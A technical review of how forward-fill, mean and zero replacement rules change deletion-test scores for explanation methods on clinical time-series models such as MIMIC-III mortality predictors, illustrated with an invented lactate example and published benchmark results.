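# Forward-fill, mean and zero replacement in tests of explanations for clinical time series models

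## How clinical records are filled in and how explanations are tested by deletion

A clinical time series model takes a patient's vital signs and laboratory results over a period of hours and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the patient will die in hospital. Most of these models are neural networks, and nobody can tell from their weights why a particular patient received a high risk. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods that give each input value an attribution, a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. Different methods produce different scores for the same patient, so evaluators commonly use a deletion test to choose between them. They remove the values that a method ranks highest, run the model again and measure how much its output changes.

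The model's input must have a number in every position, so an evaluator who removes a value has to replace it with another. Three common replacement rules are to carry the last value forward, insert a mean, or insert zero. Each has a counterpart in imputation, the practice of filling in unmeasured values before the data reach the model. This section covers imputation first because most of the laboratory data the model receives have already been filled in by the time anyone tests an explanation.

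### From bedside records to an hourly table

Intensive care units take measurements at uneven intervals. Monitors record heart rate at least hourly. Laboratories report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a couple of times a day, and lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, mostly when a clinician orders it. Each result has its own timestamp, but most sequence models are designed for evenly spaced rows.

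*MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) presents an open-source pipeline that converts units, treats impossible values as missing, and merges codes that mean the same thing (heart rate had one code in the hospital's software before 2008 and another afterwards). The pipeline then averages each variable's measurements within each hour, producing a table with one row per hour and one column per variable. Each position in the table is called a grid cell. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the last measurement in each interval.

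Most cells in such a table are empty. In the patient group that Wang and colleagues extracted, heart rate is present in 90% of hours and systolic blood pressure in 87%, but glucose in only 23%, creatinine in 8.9% and lactate in 2.8%. At those rates, a 48-hour record holds about 43 heart rates, four creatinines and one lactate. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) reports that more than 90.6% of values are missing across 181 laboratory and vital-sign variables, because clinicians order a few tests according to medical need and repeat them infrequently. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020) merged related variables, reducing the 181 to 68, but 78.25% of cells were still empty. The gaps are not random, because a doctor who orders a test often suspects something. This is called informative missingness, and a later section discusses it.

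### Filling the empty cells

*Benchmark time series data sets for PyTorch* (Darke, Missier and Bacardit, 2022) documents the usual conventions for filling in missing values in the torchtime software package. Zero imputation writes 0 into every empty cell. Mean imputation writes the variable's average over the training patients. Forward-fill repeats the most recent earlier measurement of the same variable.

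*Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2016) includes a small example that shows the difference. One variable in the example is measured at three of seven time points. Below, μ is the training mean.

| Time | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | none | 15 | 14 | none | none | none | 15 |
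| Zero imputation | 0 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Mean imputation | μ | 15 | 14 | μ | μ | μ | 15 |
| Forward-fill | μ | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Missingness indicator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Time since last measurement | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Forward-fill has nothing to carry before the first measurement, as the leftmost column shows. Torchtime inserts the training mean there, or the most common category if the variable is categorical. Harutyunyan and colleagues insert a preset "normal" value. Wang and colleagues use the patient's own mean, or the training mean if the patient never had the test. The patient's own mean must come from later hours, so it puts future information into early cells. Darke and colleagues rule this out in their package because a model that predicts in real time could not have such a value. With about one lactate measurement per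 48 hours, the stretch before the first measurement can be a large part of the column.

Models usually receive standardised data, in which each variable has its mean subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation. On that scale 0 is the mean, so zero imputation and mean imputation are the same, whereas a raw heart rate of 0 would mean the heart had stopped. The value of the mean depends on whether missing values are filled before or after standardising. Wang and colleagues standardise first and then fill. Harutyunyan and colleagues fill first and compute the mean over the filled table, so a measurement that forward-fill repeated for twenty hours counts twenty times as much as one that a new measurement replaced after an hour.

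In *Classification of postoperative surgical site infections from blood measurements with missing data*, Strauman, Bianchi and colleagues (2017) note that filling gaps with zeros introduces a strong bias, that forward-fill assumes nothing changes between tests, and that mean substitution can understate the variance. They trained networks to detect infection after surgery from ten blood tests in 883 patients. A simple recurrent network reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC, explained below) of 0.76 with mean substitution, 0.84 with forward-fill and 0.86 with zeros. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with better control over what it retains from earlier steps, scored 0.89 or 0.90 with all three methods. In *Path Imputation Strategies for Signature Models of Irregular Time Series*, Moor, Horn and colleagues (2020) also found that the choice of imputation drastically affected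 shallow signature models, while deeper ones were more robust.

That reassurance does not extend to deletion tests. Strauman and colleagues trained a separate network on each kind of filled data, so each network could adapt to its own filler. In a deletion test, the model is already trained, and the substitute may be a kind of value absent from its training data.

Che and colleagues point out that mean imputation and forward-fill make filled values indistinguishable from measured ones. Many pipelines therefore add a missingness indicator, an input that is 1 where a value was measured and 0 elsewhere, and some also add the time since the last measurement. Che and colleagues' network, GRU-D, starts from the last value and moves toward the mean as the gap grows, at a rate learned from the data. Some recent models do not fill in missing values during preprocessing. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data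 Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) leaves empty laboratory cells missing in four-hour bins and marks them with an indicator. The deletion tests this report mostly covers come from the older practice, in which every cell holds a number.

### MIMIC-III and the mortality task

The standard data set for these tests is MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers more than 60,000 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012. Harutyunyan and colleagues built a benchmark from it, and the best-known task is to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of 17 variables. The data for this task include 21,139 stays, of which 13.23% ended in death.

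Work on explanations more often follows the data preparation that Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) used in *What went wrong and when?*. They took 22,988 admissions with 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory variables, plus fixed facts such as age and sex, and averaged measurements within each hour. They dropped patients who had no measurements of one or more variables, then filled gaps in the vital signs with means and gaps in the laboratory results by forward-fill. The 28 variables over 48 hours make 1,344 grid cells per patient. Their model, a GRU, processes the table one hour at a time and updates an internal summary of everything so far. It predicts death within the next 48 hours and reached an AUC of about 0.79 on test patients.

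*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) and *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) also use 48 hours of MIMIC-III data, but their models predict death at any point in the hospital stay. "MIMIC-III mortality" therefore refers to several tasks, and a score from one paper can't be compared directly with a score from another, even when the replacement rule is the same.

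When Enguehard masked early values in this task, the predictions hardly changed, but masking the last 12 flipped the prediction for every patient whom the model had predicted to die. In a related criticism, Wang and colleagues note that the Harutyunyan benchmark leaves no gap between the observation window and the outcome, so a patient who dies at hour 48.5 may already be receiving last-minute treatment inside the window. Whatever the cause of Enguehard's result, a method that simply favours late hours would do well on a task like this.

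### Methods that produce attributions

An attribution method assigns a score to every grid cell, including the many cells that hold filled values. These methods recur throughout:

- Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each value along a straight path from a reference input, the baseline, to the patient's actual record.
- GradientSHAP does much the same with several randomly drawn baselines and averages the results.
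- Feature occlusion replaces one value at a time, in Tonekaboni and colleagues' version with a random draw, and takes the change in output as the score. An "augmented" variant draws from values of that variable that occur in the data.
- FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time and the work of Tonekaboni and colleagues, measures how much of the shift in the prediction from one hour to the next a new value accounts for, while a generative model supplies plausible values for the other variables.
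- Dynamask learns a mask over the whole table that blends as many cells as possible into a local average or blur while keeping the prediction close to the original.
- WinIT extends the same line of work by scoring a value's effect on predictions over a window of later hours, which catches delayed effects.

Several explanation methods remove or replace values to compute their scores. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods in a single framework. Each method simulates removing inputs and is defined by three choices, one of which is how to remove them. The problem of choosing a replacement therefore arises in computing many explanations as well as in testing them.

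### The deletion test step by step

1. Rank. The evaluator runs the trained model on a patient, computes the attributions and sorts the grid cells by score.
2. Remove. The evaluator marks the top of the list for removal. Enguehard takes a fixed share, 20% in the main tables and between 10% and 60% in the plots. Tonekaboni and colleagues either take the 50 highest cells of each patient or set one cutoff on the score distribution, so that some patients can lose many cells and others few.
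3. Replace. The replacement rule fills each marked cell.
4. Re-run. The same model, without retraining, processes the altered record.
5. Compare. A score summarises the difference between the outputs before and after.

Evaluators then repeat the procedure with the ranking from each explanation method and rate highest the method whose removals worsen the prediction most. Tonekaboni and colleagues reason that an important observation is an informative one, so removing it should worsen the prediction. Evaluators can also do the reverse, removing the lowest-ranked cells or keeping only the highest-ranked ones. If the explanation is good, the prediction then changes little.

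Test results also depend on choices other than the replacement rule, such as which patients are included. For their 50-cell test, Tonekaboni and colleagues used only patients whose predicted mortality risk changed by more than 0.85 during the stay, so that there was a change to explain. This is a reasonable way to get a clear signal, but the result may not hold for the average patient.

### What the scores measure

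| Score | What the evaluator computes | Good result for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AUC drop | AUC before removal minus AUC after | Higher |
| Prediction change | Size of the change in predicted risk after removing top cells | Higher |
| Accuracy after masking | Share of correct classifications after removing top cells | Lower |
| Cross-entropy | Mismatch between the predictions before and after removing top cells | Higher |
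| Comprehensiveness | Probability of the predicted class, original minus top cells removed | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Probability of the predicted class, original minus only top cells kept | Lower |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ordering. AUC depends only on the order of patients, so it doesn't change if a removal lowers everyone's predicted risk by the same amount. AUC is also calculated from the true outcomes, so the AUC drop depends on whether the removed values helped the model predict correctly, as well as on how much they influenced it. If a creatinine value pushes the model toward a wrong prediction, an explanation that ranks it highly is right about the model, but removing that value can raise the AUC.

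Prediction change is $|f(x) - f(x')|$, where $f$ is the predicted risk, $x$ is a record and $x'$ is its altered copy. It can be calculated without knowing patients' outcomes. Some evaluators remove the top-ranked cells one after another and add up the changes, which gives the cumulative prediction difference (CPD) discussed in a later section.

Enguehard used the last four scores in the table, and *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* adopted the same set. Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of dying. When the top fifth of the cells is replaced, the probability falls to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.25. When only that top fifth is kept and everything else is replaced, the probability is 0.76, so sufficiency is 0.04. Both results favour the explanation. Either score can be negative. Negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident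 with the kept cells alone than with the full record, and negative comprehensiveness means that it became more confident after losing its supposedly important inputs. Enguehard's tables contain many negative values of both scores. The sufficiency test also replaces far more of the record than the comprehensiveness test does, four fifths against one fifth in this example, so the replacement rule can affect it more.

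The accuracy that Enguehard reports after masking probably measures agreement with the model's own original predictions, since Enguehard describes the whole exercise as a comparison with those. This would explain why the values are between 0.94 and 0.996 with a fifth of the data removed, while the in-hospital mortality models of Wang and colleagues reach only about 91% with nothing removed. If so, an accuracy of 0.98 means that masking changed 2% of the classifications, and it does not measure whether the model was right.

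### No answer key and no blank

Evaluators use deletion tests because clinical data don't include correct attributions to compare against. Doctors know that high lactate is dangerous, but an attribution is a claim about what a particular network relied on, which can't be checked by reviewing charts. Enguehard found that the model's most important variables included bicarbonate, platelet count and systolic blood pressure, and cited medical studies that link them to outcomes. Such agreement makes a model look sensible, but it can't show that the attributions are correct, because a network may predict well from something else that occurs with the same illnesses.

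Simulated data can be used to check the deletion test itself, because the cells that determine the label are known. Tonekaboni and colleagues generated series in which the label switches at the first spike in one known variable, then scored each method both against the truth and by deletion, with carry-forward as the replacement rule. Integrated Gradients had the largest average AUC drop under deletion, 0.375, against 0.344 for augmented occlusion. But on a measure of how well the scores single out the correct cells, augmented occlusion reached 0.932 and Integrated Gradients only 0.671. The AUC drop for Integrated Gradients varied a great deal (±0.146), so its first place is weak evidence that it does better under deletion. In the two more complex simulations, FIT came first both under deletion and against the truth. Still, the first simulation clearly shows that a method can do well under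 deletion while giving high scores to many wrong cells, even when the model is simple.

On hospital data nobody can run that check, and there the replacement rule matters most. A network built for 28 variables over 48 hours has no way to accept 1,343 values and a hole. If the evaluator removes cell $i$ and puts $r$ in its place, the test measures

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } r),$$

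and $r$ is in the formula. When $r$ happens to lie close to the removed value, the output barely moves, however heavily the model relied on that variable. When $r$ makes the record unlike anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution input), the output may jump because the record is strange and not because information has gone. The test returns one number for both effects.

An evaluator can mark a cell as unmeasured by setting its missingness indicator to 0, but the usual kind of model still needs a number in the value's position. Changing the indicator also adds the information that nobody took the measurement. Every removal is therefore a substitution, and researchers have not settled on a standard replacement. Tonekaboni and colleagues carry the previous value forward, while Enguehard ran every comparison twice, once with each variable's average over the 48 hours and once with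 zeros.

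## One removed measurement under six replacement rules

Carrying a value forward, inserting an average and inserting zero are versions of one operation. The evaluator makes a mask with one entry per grid cell, 1 for a cell to keep and 0 for a cell to remove, and computes the altered record as

$$x'_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,r_{t,i},$$

where $x_{t,i}$ is the value of variable $i$ at hour $t$, $m_{t,i}$ is its mask entry and $r_{t,i}$ is the replacement. When the entry is 1, the cell keeps its value. When it is 0, the cell becomes $r_{t,i}$. A "masked" value is therefore one whose mask entry is 0, a convention that Enguehard calls unintuitive but keeps because earlier work used it.

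Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, allow any replacement in which a cell's own mask entry controls how far the cell changes and an entry of 1 leaves it unchanged. A deletion test needs only entries of 0 and 1, but their explanation method, Dynamask, also uses fractions, so an entry of 0.3 can give a mixture of 30% original value and 70% replacement.

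The evaluator still has to choose the value of $r$ and how many entries to set to 0. The evaluator may replace several cells even when the explanation flags only one.

### Six rules

Suppose an explanation flags one variable at one hour. The evaluator could apply any of these rules:

- **One-cell carry-forward** copies the previous hour's value into the flagged cell and leaves every other cell alone.
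- **Delete and refill** takes the measurement out of the record before imputation and runs forward-fill again. The previous measurement then covers every hour up to the next one.
- **Carry-forward to the end** copies the previous hour's value into the flagged cell and all later cells of that variable, overwriting any later measurements. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, call this END masking and identify it as the rule that Tonekaboni and colleagues used.
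- **Time-average replacement** inserts the mean of that variable over the patient's own record. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask this way.
- **Raw zero replacement** inserts 0 in the variable's original units.
- **Standardised zero replacement** inserts 0 after standardisation, which amounts to inserting the population mean. Enguehard's zeros are of this kind. *NVExplain* (2026) also uses the dataset mean, in tests on general forecasting data such as weather and exchange rates.

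### An invented patient

The following patient and model are invented to keep the arithmetic short. A laboratory measures lactate at hours 0, 4 and 8 and reports 1.8, 4.2 and 4.0 mmol/L. Forward-fill turns these three measurements into 12 hourly cells: four of 1.8, four of 4.2 and four of 4.0. The model's only input is lactate, and its predicted risk is

$$\text{risk} = \sigma(\text{mean of the 12 cells} - 4), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

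The cells sum to 40.0, so their mean is 3.33 and the risk is $\sigma(-0.67) = 0.339$. The explanation flags hour 4, the hour of the first high lactate result.

Under one-cell carry-forward, the 4.2 at hour 4 becomes 1.8. The sum falls to 37.6, the mean to 3.13 and the risk to $\sigma(-0.87) = 0.296$, a change of 0.043. The table gives the same calculation for all six rules, assuming a population mean lactate of 2.0.

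| Replacement rule | Hours 0–3 | Hour 4 | Hours 5–7 | Hours 8–11 | Risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original record) | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.339 | |
| Time-average | 1.8 | 3.33 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.323 | 0.016 |
| Standardised zero | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.299 | 0.040 |
| One-cell carry-forward | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| Raw zero | 1.8 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.266 | 0.074 |
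| Delete and refill | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.187 | 0.152 |
| Carry-forward to the end | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.100 | 0.239 |

The largest change is about 15 times the smallest, even though the patient, model and explanation are the same. A reader who saw 0.239 in one paper and 0.016 in another would probably conclude that the first paper had the better explanation method.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such tests by three components: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess each comparison, and how to combine the assessments. It concludes that choosing among the resulting tests is "not a neutral measurement choice". In the lactate example, only the altered input varies, so it produces the whole spread.

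The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between two explanations. Suppose a second explanation flags hour 0 instead of hour 4. Replacing the flagged value with raw zero changes the risk more for hour 4 (0.074) than for hour 0 (0.033). With the time-average, the change is larger for hour 0: replacing 1.8 with 3.33 raises the risk by 0.029, whereas replacing 4.2 with 3.33 lowers it by 0.016. An evaluator who scores the size of the change would then prefer the second explanation because 1.8 is further from this patient's average than 4.2 is, even though the model gives all 12 cells the same weight.

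### The value and the number of cells

In this model, the number inside $\sigma$ falls by one twelfth of the total lactate a rule removes from the table, so we can compare the rules by that total. The time-average removes 0.87, standardised zero 2.2, one-cell carry-forward 2.4 and raw zero 4.2. These four rules each edit one cell and differ only in the value they insert. Delete and refill inserts the same 1.8 as one-cell carry-forward, but in four cells, so it removes 9.6. Carry-forward to the end inserts 1.8 in eight cells and removes 18.4.

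The single-cell rules leave most of the flagged measurement in place. The laboratory reported 4.2 once, forward-fill wrote it into four cells, and three of those copies remain after the edit. One-cell carry-forward delays the rise in lactate from hour 4 to hour 5 but does not remove the high result from the record. Tonekaboni and colleagues give a related reason for carrying values forward. Observations of a variable are correlated in time, so deleting one does not eliminate its effect. Their argument applies to any slowly changing variable, even one measured every hour. Forward-filled laboratory tests are the extreme case, because the neighbouring cells are exact copies.

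Delete and refill removes all the copies and nothing else. It produces the table that the model would have received if nobody had drawn blood at hour 4. The 4.0 from hour 8 stays, so the model still receives a high lactate value. Carry-forward to the end also removes the hour-8 measurement, which the explanation did not flag. That measurement accounts for 8.8 of the 18.4 that this rule removes, or almost half of the shift inside $\sigma$. A later section covers the intermediate stopping points that Leung and colleagues proposed.

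The copies come from filling the table. Some newer networks read a list of measurements with their times, so an evaluator can delete an entry without leaving duplicates. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of several such networks on intensive care records. They removed measurements by deleting the entry, replacing its value with the training-set median, or replacing it with the patient's nearest measured value of the same variable. For a network that sorts values into bins, they scored its attention weights as an explanation. The score, which summarizes comprehensiveness over removals of increasing size, was 0.191 with deletion, 0.085 with the median and 0.053 with the nearest value. The rule therefore affects the score even when there are no filled copies. Deletion also hides that someone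 took a measurement, which probably explains part of the gap.

Even a precisely worded rule can leave the evaluator a choice. In the lactate example, the two measurements nearest to hour 4, at hours 0 and 8, are equally close. If the evaluator uses the earlier one, the flagged cell becomes 1.8 and the risk changes by 0.043. With the later one, the cell becomes 4.0 and the risk changes by 0.004.

The time-average can include or exclude the value under test. The usual formula includes it, because it averages over the whole record. Here 4.2 occupies four of the 12 cells and contributes 1.4 to the average of 3.33. If the evaluator left those four cells out, the average would be 2.9 and the change would be 0.024 instead of 0.016. The moving averages that Crabbé and van der Schaar offer for computing attributions also include the cell they replace. With a window of one hour on each side, the replacement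 for hour 4 is the mean of 1.8, 4.2 and 4.2, or 3.4.

The toy model is simpler than a clinical network in two relevant ways. It treats all hours alike, whereas the mortality model that Enguehard studied depended mostly on the last hours, which carry-forward to the end always reaches. It also treats a lactate of 0 as another low value, so the example leaves out any effect of out-of-distribution inputs.

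### When a rule changes nothing

If the replacement equals the value it replaces, the score is exactly zero. Each rule has its own cases.

Carry-forward has no effect on a stable variable. Suppose the three lactate results had all been 4.0, giving a risk of 0.5. All three forms of carry-forward, and the time-average, would replace the hour-4 result with the same value, so the risk would stay at 0.5 even though lactate is the model's only input. Standardised zero would lower the risk by 0.042 and raw zero by 0.083.

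Real variables are rarely this flat, but many come close. Enguehard noticed that a simple version of his method did much better than Dynamask. The simple version replaces masked values with the population mean while it computes attributions, and Dynamask draws its replacements from the patient's own record. He suggests this may be because many of the measurements vary little over time, in which case replacing a value with the patient's own average would barely change the record.

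One-cell carry-forward also has no effect on a cell that forward-fill has already filled. If the explanation had flagged hour 5 instead of hour 4, the rule would have replaced 4.2 with 4.2 and scored the explanation at zero, although both hours have the same value and the same weight in the model. Forward-filled cells are the majority for most laboratory tests and roughly nine in ten for creatinine. If the explanation flags hour 5, carry-forward to the end leaves hours 5 to 7 unchanged and replaces the 4.0 from hour 8 with 4.2. The risk then rises by 0.015, entirely because of a measurement that the explanation did not flag.

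At hour 0 there is no earlier value to carry forward, so the evaluator needs a default. When imputing, Moor and colleagues write 0 into standardised data before the first measurement. If the evaluator does the same, carry-forward is equivalent to standardised zero replacement for that cell. The 1.8 becomes 2.0, and the risk rises by 0.004.

Replacing values with their time-average can fail when a patient has only one measurement of a variable. If lactate is measured once, at hour 0, forward-fill writes that result into all 12 cells, so the average is the same number and the replacement changes nothing. Many real lactate records are this sparse. If the single measurement comes later, the cells before it hold a default value, which affects the average. For example, a result of 4.2 at hour 6, with the population mean of 2.0 in the earlier cells, gives an average of 3.1. The size of the change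 then depends partly on the default chosen for the early hours, a choice unrelated to the patient's blood.

Replacing a value with standardised zero has no effect if the value is already at the population mean. If a patient's lactate is 2.0 throughout, the model gives a risk of $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, and replacing every lactate cell leaves the risk at 0.119. But lactate is the reason the risk is low, since a steady 4.0 would have given 0.5. A normal result can be strong evidence that a patient is safe, yet an explanation gets no credit under this rule for identifying it. The training-set median that Yeo and colleagues use has the same weakness, at a slightly different value if the variable is skewed.

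Raw zero almost always changes a cell, because few vital signs or laboratory results are ever 0. Base excess, a measure of the blood's acid-base balance, is an exception. A healthy value is close to 0, so the rule replaces one normal result with another.

A score of zero can therefore mean that the model ignores the flagged value or that the rule put the same value back. Evaluators can tell which by counting the flagged cells whose values changed in the edit.

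## Carrying the last value forward

Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced carry-forward to deletion testing with FIT because neighbouring values are correlated. Suppose a patient's heart rate climbs from 90 to 130 at hour 20 and stays there. Overwriting hour 20 alone hardly changes a prediction made at hour 48, so an explanation that correctly flagged the climb would look wrong. Carrying the earlier value forward keeps the heart rate at 90 and removes the climb.

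That argument only works if the carried value also covers the later hours, but Tonekaboni and colleagues do not say clearly how far it extends. The README of FIT's code repository, *time series explainability*, gives commands for running the experiments and no description of the rule. Rooke, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions*, re-ran the test and describe it only as carrying forward the previous values. In the later version of that work, Leung and colleagues identify it as carry-forward to the end. If the explanation flags variable $i$ at hour $t$, the test sets

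$$x'_{s,i} = x_{t-1,i} \quad \text{for every hour } s \ge t.$$

The formula covers one flagged value, but a real test removes dozens. The invented patient from earlier has a lactate of 1.8 for four hours, 4.2 for the next four and 4.0 for the last four, with a predicted risk of 0.339. Flagging hour 4 alone holds lactate at 1.8 to the end and lowers the risk by 0.239. If the explanation flags hours 4 and 8 and the evaluator copies from the original record, hours 8 to 11 receive the 4.2 from hour 7, which the first edit had removed. The risk then falls by only 0.141, so the explanation does worse for flagging another high result. Copying from the already altered record lowers the risk by 0.239 again.

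### Results for mortality and interventions

Tonekaboni and colleagues applied the test to two models trained on MIMIC-III, the mortality model described earlier and one that predicts interventions such as non-invasive ventilation. They ran both the cutoff test and the top-50 test on each model. The cutoff test removes every value whose attribution is above the 95th percentile, which Leung and colleagues specify is calculated over the whole test set. The top-50 test covers only the patients with large changes in predicted risk.

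In the top-50 test on the mortality model, FIT had the largest AUC drop, 0.133, against 0.095 for feature occlusion and 0.056 for Integrated Gradients. The table shows the comparison methods' scores from the original experiment and the FIT scores from Rooke and colleagues' rerun. It includes three methods not yet described. DeepLIFT traces the difference between a prediction and the prediction for a reference input back through the network. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions for inputs close to one patient's data. RETAIN is a recurrent network whose attention weights serve as attributions.

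| Explanation method | AUC drop, cutoff test | AUC drop, top-50 test |
|---|---|---|
| FIT (re-run) | 0.038 ± 0.005 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.028 ± 0.006 | 0.095 ± 0.042 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.023 ± 0.003 | 0.068 ± 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 ± 0.004 | 0.067 ± 0.038 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.036 ± 0.000 | 0.065 ± 0.062 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.036 ± 0.003 | 0.056 ± 0.014 |
| LIME | 0.028 ± 0.000 | 0.032 ± 0.019 |
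| RETAIN | 0.020 ± 0.014 | 0.032 ± 0.019 |

FIT's first place is less secure than its average suggests. In the top-50 test, the ranges for FIT and feature occlusion overlap, and the variation in GradientSHAP's score is almost as large as the score itself. In the cutoff test, DeepLIFT is ahead of the re-run FIT. A conference reviewer of Tonekaboni and colleagues' paper had already remarked that the original scores of these two methods were statistically hard to tell apart. On the intervention model, GradientSHAP had the largest drop, 0.072, compared with 0.050 for FIT.

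The comparison methods also rank differently in the two tests, although both tests use carry-forward. Feature occlusion is second in the top-50 test but falls behind DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients in the cutoff test. Changing how many values each patient loses, and which patients take part, was enough to change the order.

The top-50 test produces larger drops even though it flags fewer values per patient, 50 against an average of 67 for the cutoff (5% of 1,344 grid cells). The most likely reason is the selection of patients with large risk changes, and the re-run by Leung and colleagues supports this. They describe removing 50 values from each patient and mention no such selection. In the re-run, FIT's drops were much closer together, at 0.066 with the cutoff and 0.073 with the top 50. Feature occlusion reached 0.067 with the top 50, so FIT's lead over it shrank from 0.038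 to 0.006. Leung and colleagues also trained a new model, which may account for part of the difference.

### Reasons for using the previous value

The correlation between neighbouring values is a reason to replace many cells, but it doesn't favour filling them with the previous value. Writing the population mean into hour 20 and every later hour would remove the climb in heart rate just as well. Using the previous value therefore needs a separate justification, and there are four candidates.

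Carry-forward uses no future data, which matters for a model like the mortality GRU that updates its prediction every hour. If the evaluator replaced the value at hour 20 with the patient's average over 48 hours, the prediction at hour 20 would draw on measurements from hours 21 to 47, and some of the change in output could come from those later measurements. For a model that makes a single prediction at hour 48, every value in the record is in the past, so this advantage mostly disappears.

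The carried value is also plausible, because the patient had it an hour earlier. A heart rate of 90 is an ordinary input, whereas a raw 0 is not. But repeating a plausible value for 28 hours can make an implausible series. Staff record heart rate in most hours, and it fluctuates, so the training data will include very few patients with a heart rate of exactly 90 from hour 20 to the end, and a network may well detect the difference. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, point out that a recurrent network trained on forward-filled data could learn to recognise exact repeats, and so distinguish filled values from measured ones without a missingness indicator. A network that has learned this can use a long flat stretch as evidence that staff stopped measuring, and its prediction may change for that reason.

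Tonekaboni and colleagues also replaced FIT's generative model with carry-forward, and FIT's score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. They used carry-forward here to compute attributions rather than to test them, but the result suggests that the last value is a poor substitute for the range of values that could have come next.

The third defence of carry-forward is that it matches the model's training data, since flat stretches are normal for laboratory tests. This holds for the 20 laboratory variables in Tonekaboni and colleagues' data, which they forward-filled before training. But they filled gaps in the eight vital signs with means, so the defence fails for a missed heart rate reading, which their pipeline would have replaced with a mean rather than the previous reading.

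Even for laboratory tests, forward-filled data don't fully match real records. Laboratories commonly report creatinine and bicarbonate from the same blood sample, so the two columns tend to change in the same hour. If an explanation flags only creatinine, the explanation test carries the last creatinine value forward while bicarbonate keeps changing. Each column alone would resemble the model's training data, but the combination would resemble it less.

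### How often staff measure

The fourth defence of forward-fill is that clinical staff measure a variable as often as they believe or observe it to change, so if nobody has repeated a test, the value has probably changed little. Lipton and colleagues used this intuition to justify forward-fill in their work with 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. Heart rate, for example, can change within minutes, so staff check it constantly, while they check blood pH far less often.

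Lipton and colleagues compared forward-fill with zero imputation in models that predict diagnoses. Forward-fill gave the higher AUC for logistic regression (0.820 against 0.811) and for a simple feedforward network (0.838 against 0.826), but zeros were slightly better for a recurrent network (0.866 against 0.860). The researchers suspect that the recurrent network learned to treat zeros as "not measured" and that forward-fill interfered with this. They compared only predictive accuracy and did not check how far values moved between measurements, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether the carried values were right.

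The intuition behind forward-fill is sensible for imputation but doesn't apply well to deletion tests. Imputation fills the hours in which staff chose not to measure, and their choice is evidence that little had changed. A deletion test removes a measurement that staff chose to take. By the same reasoning, they took it because they thought the value might have changed, so the previous value is least reliable where the test inserts it. This objection is weaker for routine tests, such as blood taken every morning from every patient, because their timing depends more on the ward's schedule than on whether staff suspect a change.

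Carried values also become stale. Staff in the MIMIC-III data measured creatinine about once every 11 hours. If they chose that interval because creatinine can change meaningfully within it, a carried value is reasonable for about 11 hours. If a result from hour 11 is carried to the end of a 48-hour record, it is used for another 36 hours, across perhaps three later blood draws. The score then includes all the drift in the patient's kidney function since hour 11, and that drift is attributed to the one result that the explanation flagged. Che and colleagues designed GRU-D to address the same problem in imputation.

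### Change and level

A more basic objection is that carry-forward measures how far a value has moved since the previous reading and takes no account of how high or low it is. The algebra is short for a model that adds up its inputs before converting the sum into a risk. If the model gives every hour of a variable the weight $w$, then replacing one cell with the previous value lowers the sum by

$$w\,(x_t - x_{t-1}),$$

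and carrying the value to the end of a record of $T$ hours lowers it by

$$w \sum_{s=t}^{T-1} (x_s - x_{t-1}).$$

Replacing one cell with the population mean $\mu$ would instead lower the sum by $w\,(x_t - \mu)$. When any of these expressions is negative, the sum rises. If every lactate value in the record were 3 mmol/L higher, the patient would be far sicker and the model would predict a higher risk, but both carry-forward expressions would stay the same because the added amount cancels. A persistently dangerous value therefore scores as unimportant at every hour after the first.

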